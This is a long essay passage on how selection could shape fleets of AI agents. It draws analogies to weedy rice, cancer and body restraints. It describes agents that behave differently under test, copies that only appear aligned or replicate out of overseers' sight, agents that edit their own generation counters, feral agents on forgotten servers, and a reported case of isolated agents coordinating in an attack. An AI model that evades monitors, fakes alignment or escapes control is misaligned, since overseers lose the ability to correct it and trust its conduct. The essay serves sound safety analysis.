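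An owner who holds all the copies of her obedient agents can recall them more easily than a breeder can recall any animal. The agents stop when she tells them to, and she can restore last year's agents exactly from a backup, whereas fox breeders cannot return to the animals of 1959. If someone else has a copy, she cannot recall it, just as a farmer cannot recall weed seed from a neighbour's field. She may also come to depend on the agents, as villagers did on grain. Once nobody at her firm can trade without them, deleting them would mean closing the business.

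Crops sometimes escape farmers' control. Weedy rice descends from cultivated rice that regained the ability to scatter its seed, and *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice* reports that this reversal has happened independently several times around the world. *Genomic variation associated with local adaptation of weedy rice during de-domestication* found six main origins in four Chinese provinces alone. One weedy plant per square metre can reduce the rice yield by more than 200 kg per hectare. Weedy rice has escaped the farmer's control over its reproduction, but it is specialised to rice fields and still depends on the water and ploughed soil that the farmer provides.

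An agent could go feral in the same partial way. It would still need a server, access to a language model and money to pay for both, so "feral" would mean only that no one could stop it or its copies. A forgotten server would be enough for this to happen, without the AI escaping, which is how Open Forum describes the danger. If Anna gives her agents a payment card and tells them to expand, then dies without telling anyone about one of the servers, the agents there can go on opening accounts for as long as the profits cover the bills. Unlike rice plants, which had to evolve the ability to spread without a farmer, Anna's agents could spread without her from the day she gave them the card.

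## Whether the owner's approval still decides what is copied

The agents on Anna's forgotten server multiply without anyone's permission. On the servers she knows about, she can require her approval before anyone copies a configuration. An approval filter is the step at which an owner, or someone acting for the owner, decides whether to keep and copy a configuration. The breeder view depends on this step, because a breeder who never rejects an animal isn't selecting for any trait.

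### When approval changes what spreads

An owner's approval can be strict without changing how common a particular trait is. Suppose Anna can afford only one new account for every ten candidate configurations, so she rejects nine out of ten by drawing lots. If a tenth of the candidates prefer mining shares, about a tenth of the survivors will too. In the Price equation, random rejection lowers every candidate's w in the same proportion, so the first term stays the same. A filter binds on a trait, meaning that it changes how common the trait becomes, only if candidates with and without the trait have different chances of rejection.

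Suppose Anna's fleet produces 100 candidate versions for the next quarter. Ten of them ask for a broader mandate whenever the current one rules out a promising trade. An obedient agent can do this, as long as it accepts the answer. Anna has said yes a few times, so versions that ask have had more markets to trade in and have earned more.

Anna has no time to study 100 versions, so another AI gives her a shortlist of the ten with the highest returns. The shortlist includes five of the ten versions that ask and five of the 90 that don't. The trait has gone from 10% of the candidates to 50% of the shortlist before Anna has looked at any of them.

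Anna doesn't want a fleet that keeps pressing for more authority, so she rejects every version she notices doing this. If she catches 60% of them, she rejects three and approves two, along with the five that don't press for more. The trait is now in two of the seven approved versions, or 29%, almost three times its share among the candidates.

To see how many she would have to catch, it helps to use odds, the number of versions with the trait divided by the number without it. The shortlist multiplied the odds by nine, from 1/9 to 1. If Anna catches a share c of the versions with the trait and wrongly rejects a share e of the others, then:

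odds after approval = odds among candidates × 9 × (1 − c) / (1 − e)

If the owner rejects no harmless versions, the odds return to 1/9 only when 1 − c is 1/9, so she must catch about 89% of the harmful ones. If she rejects one harmless version in five, she must catch about 91%.

At a catch rate of 60%, the trait takes over within a few rounds. The table assumes that each round's candidates resemble the versions Anna approved in the round before, and that the shortlist favours the trait equally strongly in every round.

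| Round | Share of candidates with the trait | Share of shortlist | Share of approved versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 29% | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 93% | 84% |

The catch rate must also count the versions Anna never opens. If she reads two of the ten shortlisted folders and notices the habit in 90% of those she reads that have it, she catches only 18% overall. Whether her approval decides what is copied therefore depends on what makes the shortlist and how much of it she reads.

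### Software that chooses which agents to copy

In the best-known system that selects among agents automatically, no person approves individual copies. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this program, which improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the program tests each new version.

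The process starts with one simple agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with its number of working offspring, but never reaches zero. The parent studies the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on ten coding problems, then on 50 more if it passes, and gives the strongest agents a longer test. A new agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

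After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agent's code. One change let an agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and another had it attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer.

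The archive mattered because good agents sometimes descended from poor ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Avida's programs likewise reached the hardest logic function through a harmful mutation. An owner who approves only immediate improvements would have rejected the worse intermediate versions in both cases.

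The improved code still had an advantage when the researchers changed the language model, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the process had not used, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%. This is only a partial version of the swap test, because the researchers changed the model but kept the rest of the configuration and didn't vary the owner.

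As Boudry pointed out in the 2026 exchange, people still set the criterion, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. But nobody asked whether a given agent had habits that its makers would dislike. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property people want, such as safety, agents could become worse in that respect over generations. They ran the agents in isolation, limited their running time and recorded every change, and they found no harmful behaviour.

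Later systems have taken over more of the procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, the branches that descend from a common ancestor. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, so they have more control over which variants arise. People can still decide which variants survive, as long as the systems can't change the test.

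### How much people still review

Code review resembles Anna's approval, and there are good records of what happens when AI increases the amount to review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the change becomes part of the product. A pull request is a change to a program rather than a new agent, but reviewing either takes up people's limited attention.

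*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests they completed, with the help of AI. They reached the target ten months later. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

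| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Suppose reviewers notice an unwanted habit 90% of the time when they comment and never when they approve silently. The catch rate would have fallen from 35% to 19%. Both rates are far below the 89% that Anna needs, though silent reviewers presumably notice some things.

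People still scrutinized AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. But each piece of code got less human attention, whether or not it had the label, because there was so much more code.

Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive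 people accounted for it. The rate for "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

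At Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, the candidates include parts of future AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint on the company's work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

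About 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour and don't select agents for copying. An unwanted habit that is harmless in any single transcript would therefore be unlikely to reach people this way, though staff also see the work of the agents they supervise.

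The 26% figure also comes largely from AI judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. A grader that runs on the same model as the workers may have the same blind spots, and this problem also arises if Anna's shortlisting AI runs on the model that her traders use. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that they will have access comparable to that of employees.

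### Traits that get past the test

More reading would not help if the trait doesn't show while someone is looking. Joel Lehman and co-authors, who collected stories from researchers in digital evolution, describe an experimenter who wanted to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Some programs evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not copying themselves there. The test caught none of these programs, although it targeted the right trait, and the main population sped up anyway.

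A trading agent could pass Anna's test in a similar way while obeying every instruction. Suppose one version's files contain the rule "trade small until the account is a month old", and Anna tries out new versions for two weeks. That version will look cautious in every trial, and she will learn how it trades at full size only after she has copied it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as it did with the weeds that hand-weeders mistook for rice. Anna could run the trial in an account more than a month old, just as Avida's experimenter could make his test look more like the main environment.

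Approval can also fail because the trait affects the person who approves. In 2025, some chatbot users described personas that had emerged during long conversations, often mystical ones that claimed to be conscious. Some posted text that others could paste into their own chats to bring out a similar persona. These reports are anecdotal. Nobody knows how many people took part, and some of the personas may owe more to the users' prompts than to the chatbot.

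If the stories are roughly right, users approved every copy of the persona, but the company that made the chatbot had not chosen to spread it. Suppose users pass on one in five conversations with a persona that flatters them and one in twenty of the rest. The odds that a persona flatters its user then rise fourfold with each round of copying. Users' approval strongly affects what is copied, but it favours a trait that a more detached judge might have rejected.

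### Whether approving a criterion is enough

Many owners will stop approving individual copies and approve only the rule that selects them. There is a good case that this is enough. Anna doesn't care about most of the differences between her agents, so it makes no difference to her whether the profitable versions also prefer mining shares. Where she does care, she can change the rule. If the shortlist counted only the returns that each version earned within its original mandate, asking for more would bring no advantage. About one in ten shortlisted versions would then have the habit, without Anna reading any folders.

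Anna would first have to know about the habit, but finding a common trait is much easier than removing every instance of it. If she reads five of the ten shortlisted folders, chosen at random, and notices the habit 60% of the time when it is present, she has about an 86% chance of noticing it at least once. She can then correct the criterion, which applies to every later candidate, including those she never reads.

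The evidence on software also gives this case some support. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly while human review thinned. Completion rates changed little, although lenient review would produce high rates anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' study, selecting for one measurable skill also improved a broader one, as the agents selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against the first agent's 14.2%.

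We can learn little from these results about traits that the criterion leaves out. He et al. note that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some loss of quality. Approving a criterion works best if the owner can name what matters and the results appear soon. A habit of asking for more authority meets neither condition well, because it may cause trouble only after Anna has said yes many times.

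An owner can also contribute to selection by choosing the criterion. If Anna thinks of counting only returns within the mandate and Boris doesn't, their fleets will differ because their owners differ. The difference lasts beyond Anna's retirement only if her successor keeps the rule and goes on correcting it. Once the rule is written as a script, though, anyone with access can copy it.

### Alignment as insurance

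Owners decide what to copy, and also what to restore after a failure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically how the decision to restore could favour AI that benefits people. In its model, the copies in an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can hit all of them at once. After such a fault, copies leave successors only if humans restore them or they can restore themselves.

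Each copy is either aligned, devoting a fraction c of its resources to a service to humans, or self-directed, devoting all of them to replication. A lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that are aligned.

Being aligned in this sense is different from being obedient. Anna's agents put all their profits into new accounts because she told them to, so they are obedient but self-directed. An agent that gave a tenth of her profits to a hospital against her orders would be aligned but disobedient. Clara's agents could be both obedient and aligned, if avoiding arms makers serves humanity.

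In the simplest version of the model, the long-run growth rate of a lineage is:

p · log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) · log[m(1 − cf)]

Here p is the chance of a shock in any generation, and m is the number of successors a self-directed copy has in a normal generation. After a shock, each copy has h_A successors by recovering on its own, plus h_H more if humans restore it. Humans restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose.

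The first term rises with f because alignment brings help after a shock, and the second falls because alignment uses up resources in normal times. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so a lineage that grows quickly for twenty generations and then loses everything has nothing left to multiply. Selection can therefore favour some alignment as insurance against shocks, even though alignment lowers the average number of successors.

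The share of aligned copies that grows fastest in the long run is:

f* = p/c − [(1 − p)/(2s − 1)] × (1 − s + h_A/h_H)

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1. Suppose shocks hit 5% of generations and alignment uses 10% of resources. If humans always choose correctly and the AI can't restore itself, the best share is 50%. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, it is 38%. If the AI can also restore itself one-fifth as well as humans can, the best share falls to 14%.

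With these figures, selection favours no alignment if humans choose correctly less than about 74% of the time, even when the AI depends on them completely. It also favours no alignment once the AI's capacity to restore itself exceeds about 53% of the human capacity, however well humans choose.

An AI lineage can cross the second threshold without becoming more capable. If humans can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less help as the population grows. Suppose humans choose with 90% accuracy and the AI can restore itself one-tenth as well as they can. The best share is then 26%. If the number of copies triples, the ratio h_A/h_H also triples, and the best share falls to 2.5%. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company faced the same problem when the number of pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

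Stricter control doesn't always help either. Lo and Zhao also model a period when humans decide which copies may replicate and penalise those they judge to be self-directed. Some copies avoid the penalty by merely appearing aligned, and others replicate where humans can't see them. In one example, genuine alignment reduces growth by 10%, appearing aligned by 15% and hiding by 20%, and humans misjudge one copy in ten. Genuinely aligned copies grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's successors. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed copies grow faster. If it is stronger, it harms the aligned copies that humans misjudge so much that copies which only appear aligned grow faster.

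In this example, an owner who rejects candidates outright, which is a penalty of 100%, would favour the genuine ones only if she wrongly rejected fewer than about 5.6% of them. This is a reason to worry about wrong rejections as well as missed ones, although the result assumes that a candidate that looks good enough always passes.

### Why careful choosing is a public good

Someone also has to spend time and money to choose accurately. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people examine AI systems before helping them, and others help without checking. If everyone shares equally in the benefits of better AI, people who skip the checking do better than those who do it and gradually replace them. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because people can enjoy it without contributing.

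Careful people can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when there are enough of them. Suppose they choose correctly 95% of the time and everyone else chooses at random. With the same shock rate and cost of alignment as before, selection favours any alignment only if more than 54% of people are careful. Below that share, being careful brings no benefit and the number of careful people falls further.

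Anna keeps much of the benefit of checking her own agents, because she avoids the losses a bad one would cause. But when she influences something she shares with others, they benefit too. If she reports a fault in a popular skill or stops paying for a model that behaves badly, Boris gains as much as she does without any effort or expense. We would therefore expect owners to check their own files more carefully than the shared models and skills that every configuration contains.

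Alignment that humans have imposed also declines once they stop choosing what is copied. In the paper's example, alignment reduces growth by 5% in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If humans restore copies indiscriminately, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8% of its former value within one human generation.

The model has no owners or firms, and Lo and Zhao list selection through human organisations among the things they left out, so we can't use it to determine whether Anna or her files explain her growth. They also describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of quantities such as the accuracy of human choices. The most useful result for owners is that human control over copying and restoring secures alignment only if people also choose accurately and AI still needs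 their help.

### Thresholds that a regulator could check

When nobody wants to pay for a public good, a common remedy is a rule that applies to everyone. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess how readily a system can evolve, and they list five properties to look for. Anna's firm has all five, although every agent in it is obedient.

| Property to assess | Anna's firm |
|---|---|
| The system creates new instances by itself | Agents open accounts under a standing mandate |
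| Prompts, memories, tools or code persist into later versions | Each new account starts from a copy of the folder |
| Something produces variation | Agents rewrite their notes, and owners install skills |
| Something selects among the variants | Profits pay for new accounts |
| The system can act on the outside world | Agents use a brokerage and the internet |

Rana and Singh illustrate the urgency with Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its prompt, subagents, skills and memory while it runs. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, tool and adapter came from. They would also make release conditional on explicit limits. Agents could not acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its maker could revoke, and developers would have to run shutdown tests they had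 specified in advance.

The ban on unsupervised deployment would end Anna's standing mandate in its present form and restore an approval step, because she would have to sign off each new account. But she could sign 43 forms in a few minutes without opening a folder, so signing alone would not make rejection depend on any of the agent's traits. The revocable signatures might help more, since they would let her withdraw a bad version from every account after discovering the problem.

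Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their letter gives no numbers. Lineage records would let Anna measure approval directly. She could count how many candidates, shortlisted versions and approved versions asked for a broader mandate, and compare the odds at each stage. If the odds were higher among approved versions than among candidates, her approval would not be holding the trait back, however many versions she had rejected. She could make this comparison only for traits that someone had recorded.

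## Cancer and selection among one owner's agents

Anna can approve or reject only the versions that reach her. Between her decisions, the agents she already runs may come to differ from one another and compete for her computing budget. Animals have the same problem. Their bodies consist of trillions of cells that copy themselves with occasional errors, and a cancer develops when some of these cells multiply in ways that harm the body.

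### A tumour as an evolving population

*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, by the pathologist Peter Nowell (1976), described a tumour as an evolving population of cells. A change in one normal cell lets it multiply faster than its neighbours. Its descendants make more genetic errors than normal cells, and nearly all the resulting variants die, because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant multiplies faster than the rest of the tumour, and its descendants take over until a still faster variant appears.

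A tumour meets Lewontin's conditions. Its cells vary in their genes and chromosomes, each cell passes its changes on when it divides, and the variants multiply at different rates. Space and nutrients are also scarce, so one group of cells usually grows by displacing another.

Part of Nowell's evidence came from women who inherit two versions of an enzyme, one encoded on each X chromosome. Each of a woman's cells switches off one X chromosome, so normal tissue is a mixture of cells that use one version and cells that use the other. The cells in a tumour typically all use the same version, as they would if they had a single ancestor. Nowell also cited a study of rat tumours whose cells tended to gain an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12 as the tumours became more abnormal.

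Biologists long thought this process was linear, with each dominant variant replacing the one before. According to the review *Cancer evolution* (2021), Gloria Heppner challenged that view by showing that one tumour can contain genetically different cells side by side.

### Mutant cells in healthy tissue

Variants that outgrow their neighbours are also common in people who have no cancer. In sun-exposed skin from four people aged 55 to 73, about a quarter of the cells had a cancer-gene mutation that had helped them spread, according to *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019). The lining of the oesophagus mutates about ten times more slowly, but selection there is stronger. By middle age, clones (groups of cells descended from one cell) with mutations in cancer genes make up most of it. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis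 of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026) reports that such clones occupy under 10% of the lining in people in their twenties and up to 80% in people over 60. Yet only about 9,200 people a year in the UK are diagnosed with oesophageal cancer, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute.

Some of the mutations that spread best in healthy tissue seem to have little to do with cancer. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, studied cells from the mouths of 1,042 volunteers and found 46 genes in which mutations helped cells to spread. Among donors aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cells had such a mutation in a gene called NOTCH1 and about 3% had one in TP53. Among head and neck cancers, 16% have a mutated NOTCH1 and 69% have a mutated TP53. In the oesophagus, NOTCH1 mutations are more common in healthy cells than in cancers. Judging a mutation's danger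 by how widely it had spread would therefore wrongly rank NOTCH1 above TP53.

Mutant clones that spread can even protect the tissue. *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours* (Colom, Herms and colleagues, 2021) reports that most new tumours in the mouse oesophagus disappeared because the mutant clones around them crowded them out. *Cell competition* describes mice in which mutant cells replaced the whole lining. A year or more later the mice were healthy and had no tumours there, although the cells were about 30% more crowded. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that the mutations that help healthy clones spread also slow tumour growth.

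Selection among cells therefore need not destroy the body. But it favours whatever helps a cell multiply, regardless of the effect on the organ, so Martincorena suggests that the spread of mutant clones might gradually impair tissues and contribute to ageing.

### How bodies restrain their own cells

Most animals begin life as a single cell, so the cells of a young animal have almost identical genes. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* why this limits conflict between cells. If a mutant cell multiplies selfishly in a parent's body, its descendants usually die when the parent does. If the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring has it, so the mutant cells have no normal neighbours to exploit, and the offspring as a whole competes with healthier animals.

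Some animals can reproduce for a long time without a single-cell stage. Laboratory strains of one flatworm have reproduced by splitting for decades, and they seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. Howe and colleagues think that even an occasional single-cell generation may be enough to prevent conflict. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024) found that species that always start from one cell have no more cells or cell types than species that split. Starting from one cell may also have another advantage. In the models of *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles*, selection often favours it because the parent gives up very little and so keeps the advantages of being large.

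Bodies also limit how often a cell can divide. Telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, get shorter as cells divide, and cells normally stop dividing when their telomeres become very short. Human cells in a laboratory dish manage roughly 50 divisions. This limit helps because most variants die, so a tumour needs far more divisions than its size suggests. If every tumour cell survived, the limit would be useless, because 50 doublings would produce about 10¹⁵ cells, some 30 times as many as an adult has.

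Mutations in the gene POT1 lengthen telomeres and so bypass the limit on cell division. About 3% of cancers have them, according to *Telomere length of both parents contributes to heritable POT1 cancer-predisposition syndrome*. Armanios (2022), in *The Role of Telomeres in Human Disease*, reports that people with inherited short telomeres, whose cells reach the limit sooner, rarely get the solid tumours typical of old age but are prone to premature ageing, particularly of the lungs and blood.

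The immune system removes some abnormal cells. *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas* reports that people with weakened immunity after an organ transplant have a higher risk of cancers of the kidney, bladder, skin and several other organs. The paper notes that researchers have not disputed the immune system's control of cancers caused by viruses, so those cases are weaker evidence of its power over other tumours. *Association between Immunosuppressive Therapy Utilized in the Treatment of Autoimmune Disease* describes three phases in the interaction between tumour and immune system: elimination, equilibrium and escape. In escape, the remaining cells are those the immune system fails to recognise, much as weeds that look like rice spread because they go unrecognised. Treatment can have a similar effect, since a drug may kill most of a tumour's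 clones and leave the resistant ones free to expand (Greaves and Maley 2012, *Clonal Evolution in Cancer*).

Large animals need stronger restraints on their cells than small ones. An elephant has perhaps a hundred times as many cells as a person and can live nearly as long. If each cell were equally likely to start a cancer, most elephants would die of it young, but they seem to get cancer less often than people do. Biologists call the lack of correlation between body size and cancer across species Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Part of elephants' protection may come from extra copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. Elephants have about 20 copies and people have one, but most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists don't yet know how much they contribute.

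### What selection inside a fleet would need

Suppose Anna adds a research department of 1,000 subagents to her firm. Each follows an instruction to find as many trading ideas as it can for its computing time. Normally they would all start from the same files, report their ideas and stop, so no difference between them would outlast a session.

Selection among the subagents would need memory that lasts from one day to the next. New subagents would also have to start from the files of successful ones instead of from Anna's folder. And they would have to compete for a budget, because otherwise a fast-growing lineage would add to the fleet without displacing anything. Anna could create these conditions with a short script that gives each lineage computing time in proportion to the ideas it produced the day before, and starts the lineage's new members from its notes.

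Suppose one subagent notes that large companies are quicker to research, because other analysts have already covered them. Its lineage produces more ideas per hour, so the script gives it more time. Every member is doing what Anna asked. But her trading rules work best on small companies that few people follow, so her profits fall as the lineage spreads.

A lineage could also grow by neglecting shared work. Howe and colleagues describe bacteria in long-lasting lung infections that release a substance that collects iron, and any nearby bacterium can use that iron. Mutants that stop making the substance save the resources needed to make it, still get the iron, and spread rapidly. In Anna's fleet, a lineage that reads the shared notes but never adds to them would similarly have more time for finding ideas, and its instruction doesn't include writing notes for others.

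Unlike a cancer cell, which multiplies because it has escaped the body's normal controls on growth, an obedient lineage grows only because Anna's script gives it more time. She can stop it by changing the script, as long as she notices that her firm's research has narrowed. But a spreading lineage isn't necessarily harmful. If subagents that prefer large companies are crowding out others that rely on rumours, deleting the first group could let the second spread, just as removing harmless clones from an oesophagus might make room for worse ones.

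The body's restraints all have rough equivalents in a fleet, and each can fail in a similar way.

| Restraint in a body | Equivalent in Anna's fleet | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single-cell start to each generation | She resets every agent to one master copy | The master copy acquires the harmful habit |
| A limit on cell division | She caps the number of generations of copies | An agent can edit its own generation counter |
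| Immune removal | A monitor deletes agents that break a rule | Agents with faults the monitor doesn't test for remain |
| Extra copies of a tumour-suppressor gene | An agent must pass several checks before anyone copies it | All the checks run on the same model and miss the same things |

Peto's paradox applies to fleets too. If each agent has a 0.1% chance a year of starting a harmful lineage, a fleet of 43 has about a 4% chance a year of getting at least one, and a fleet of 4,300 has about a 99% chance. For the larger fleet to be as safe as the smaller one, the risk per agent has to be a hundred times lower. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful lineages would together miss 0.1%, which would be enough. But if the checks tend to miss the same lineages, the second and third add little.

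### Resetting every agent to a master copy

The single-cell start is the easiest restraint to imitate and to put numbers on. Suppose a lineage starts with 1% of Anna's research budget, and its budget grows 5% a day relative to the rest. After d days, its odds are:

share / (1 − share) = (1/99) × 1.05^d

After 100 days the lineage has about 57% of the budget. If Anna resets every agent to her master copy every ten days, the lineage disappears each time. Even if the same habit reappears in 1% of the fleet immediately after every reset, it grows to only 1.6% before the next reset.

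How often she needs to do this depends on how fast the lineage grows. The table shows the largest share the lineage reaches if it restarts at 1% after each reset.

| Time between resets | Lineage gains 5% a day | Lineage gains 20% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 30 days | 4.2% | 71% |
| 90 days | 45% | Over 99.9% |

A reset works only if it covers every place where the difference is stored. If Anna restores AGENTS.md but not the shared notes, the new subagents will read the advice about large companies when they start.

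She will also want to update the master copy sometimes, because otherwise the fleet would never learn. If she replaces it at each reset with the files of a randomly chosen subagent, there is about a 44% chance that over a year, or 36 resets, she picks one with the habit at least once, and from then on every agent has it. Even if the habit gave no advantage, the chance would be 30%, so most of the risk comes from copying an agent that nobody has examined. If she picks the subagent with the most ideas, she will probably spread the habit sooner. An egg has the same weakness, but a harmful mutation in one egg affects one animal among many, while a harmful habit in the master copy affects Anna's only firm.

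Competition between firms might eventually remove a harmful habit, but only if enough firms are competing. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on natural selection and agency, gives a rough condition. It starts from the point that chance hides any advantage smaller than about one divided by the number of competitors. Suppose a trait gives some parts of a larger whole an advantage s over the other parts, and costs the whole r times s. The trait can spread among the parts and persist if:

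1/N_parts ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N_wholes)

Suppose the habit gives its lineage a 5% advantage and puts the firm at a disadvantage a tenth as large, or 0.5%. With 1,000 subagents, the advantage is well above the lower limit of 0.1%, so the habit spreads easily. With 100 competing firms, it is below the upper limit of 10%, so competition between firms is too weak to remove the habit. With 1,000 firms, the upper limit falls to 1%, and firms with the habit should lose out. The condition is simplified and assumes that subagents and firms reproduce at the same rate. Since firms fail far less often than subagents multiply, a harmful habit would in practice have even more room to spread.

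### Habits that spread without any copying

A habit can also spread through a group of agents without anyone copying an agent. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied whether language models keep the behaviour they learned in training once they start learning from experience. In one test, eight agents played an investment game for three rounds. Each round, every agent chose whether to invest in a shared pool or keep its money. If enough agents invested, everyone's capital grew, by 20% in a typical version. If too few did, the investors lost money and the others kept theirs. Each agent then saw what the others had chosen and how it had turned out.

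The researchers called investing "collusion" and trained some versions of the model to avoid it. When four investors were enough for success, the untrained model initially colluded 76.8% of the time and the two trained versions 57.1% and 35.7%. The effect of the training then wore off. When two or four investors were enough, early successes encouraged the others and collusion increased. When the pool needed six or eight, early failures discouraged them and collusion often fell almost to zero. In one run with a trained version, the number of investors rose from five to seven to all eight.

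Han and colleagues conclude that training offers only limited protection against this kind of drift. Their test is weaker evidence of misbehaviour than the word "collusion" suggests, because the agents were told to maximise their final capital and that investing in a pool could make everyone richer. An agent that invests after seeing five others succeed is following those instructions. The test does show that agents can abandon a trained preference within a few rounds because of what they see others do.

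Training worked better in another test. Eight agents in two opposing groups negotiated for six rounds over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Agents increasingly proposed changes against their own group's preference, but a version trained to stay in its role rarely did. Here, too, the instructions conflicted, since each agent had a role to keep but was rewarded partly for how close its proposal came to the final result.

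An agent's habits can also drift when it has no other agents to imitate. In a third test, Han and colleagues charged agents more for solving a problem with computer code than for reasoning it out. They gave the agents easy problems, which rarely needed code, and then hard ones. A version trained to use code did so on 57% of the hard problems if it had seen no easy ones, but on only 17% after five rounds of easy ones. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59% to 45%. Anna's research subagents could make a similar mistake if they learned their methods from large companies and then applied them to small ones.

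None of these tests involved selection among agents. In the investment game, the same eight agents played throughout, and nobody copied a successful one or removed an unsuccessful one. The habit of investing spread from agent to agent, so it was a replicator in Dawkins's broad sense. But the agents' model and instructions stayed the same. Only the record of earlier rounds changed, and clearing it would have restored the agents' original behavior.

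The same distinction applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test in July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is strong evidence that the agents coordinated, but not that they evolved.

### Cancers that outlive their host

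Selection inside one body is limited, according to Howe and colleagues, because it lasts at most a lifetime, conditions within a tumour change too quickly for cells to adapt to them, and a successful mutant can't usually spread to another body. Tumours can become better at spreading through the body, but they don't evolve anything as complex as an eye.

A few cancers have escaped these limits. One passes between dogs when they mate, and its cells all descend from a single dog that lived several thousand years ago. Another, first seen in 1996, passes between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces, and it has killed most of the devils in many areas. Mussels, clams and related animals also have transmissible cancers. Rainey regards these cancers as Darwinian populations in their own right, because they accumulate mutations and undergo selection over many generations. Like Tierra's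 parasites, they descend from the kind of organism they exploit. Howe and colleagues add that the cancers have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences.

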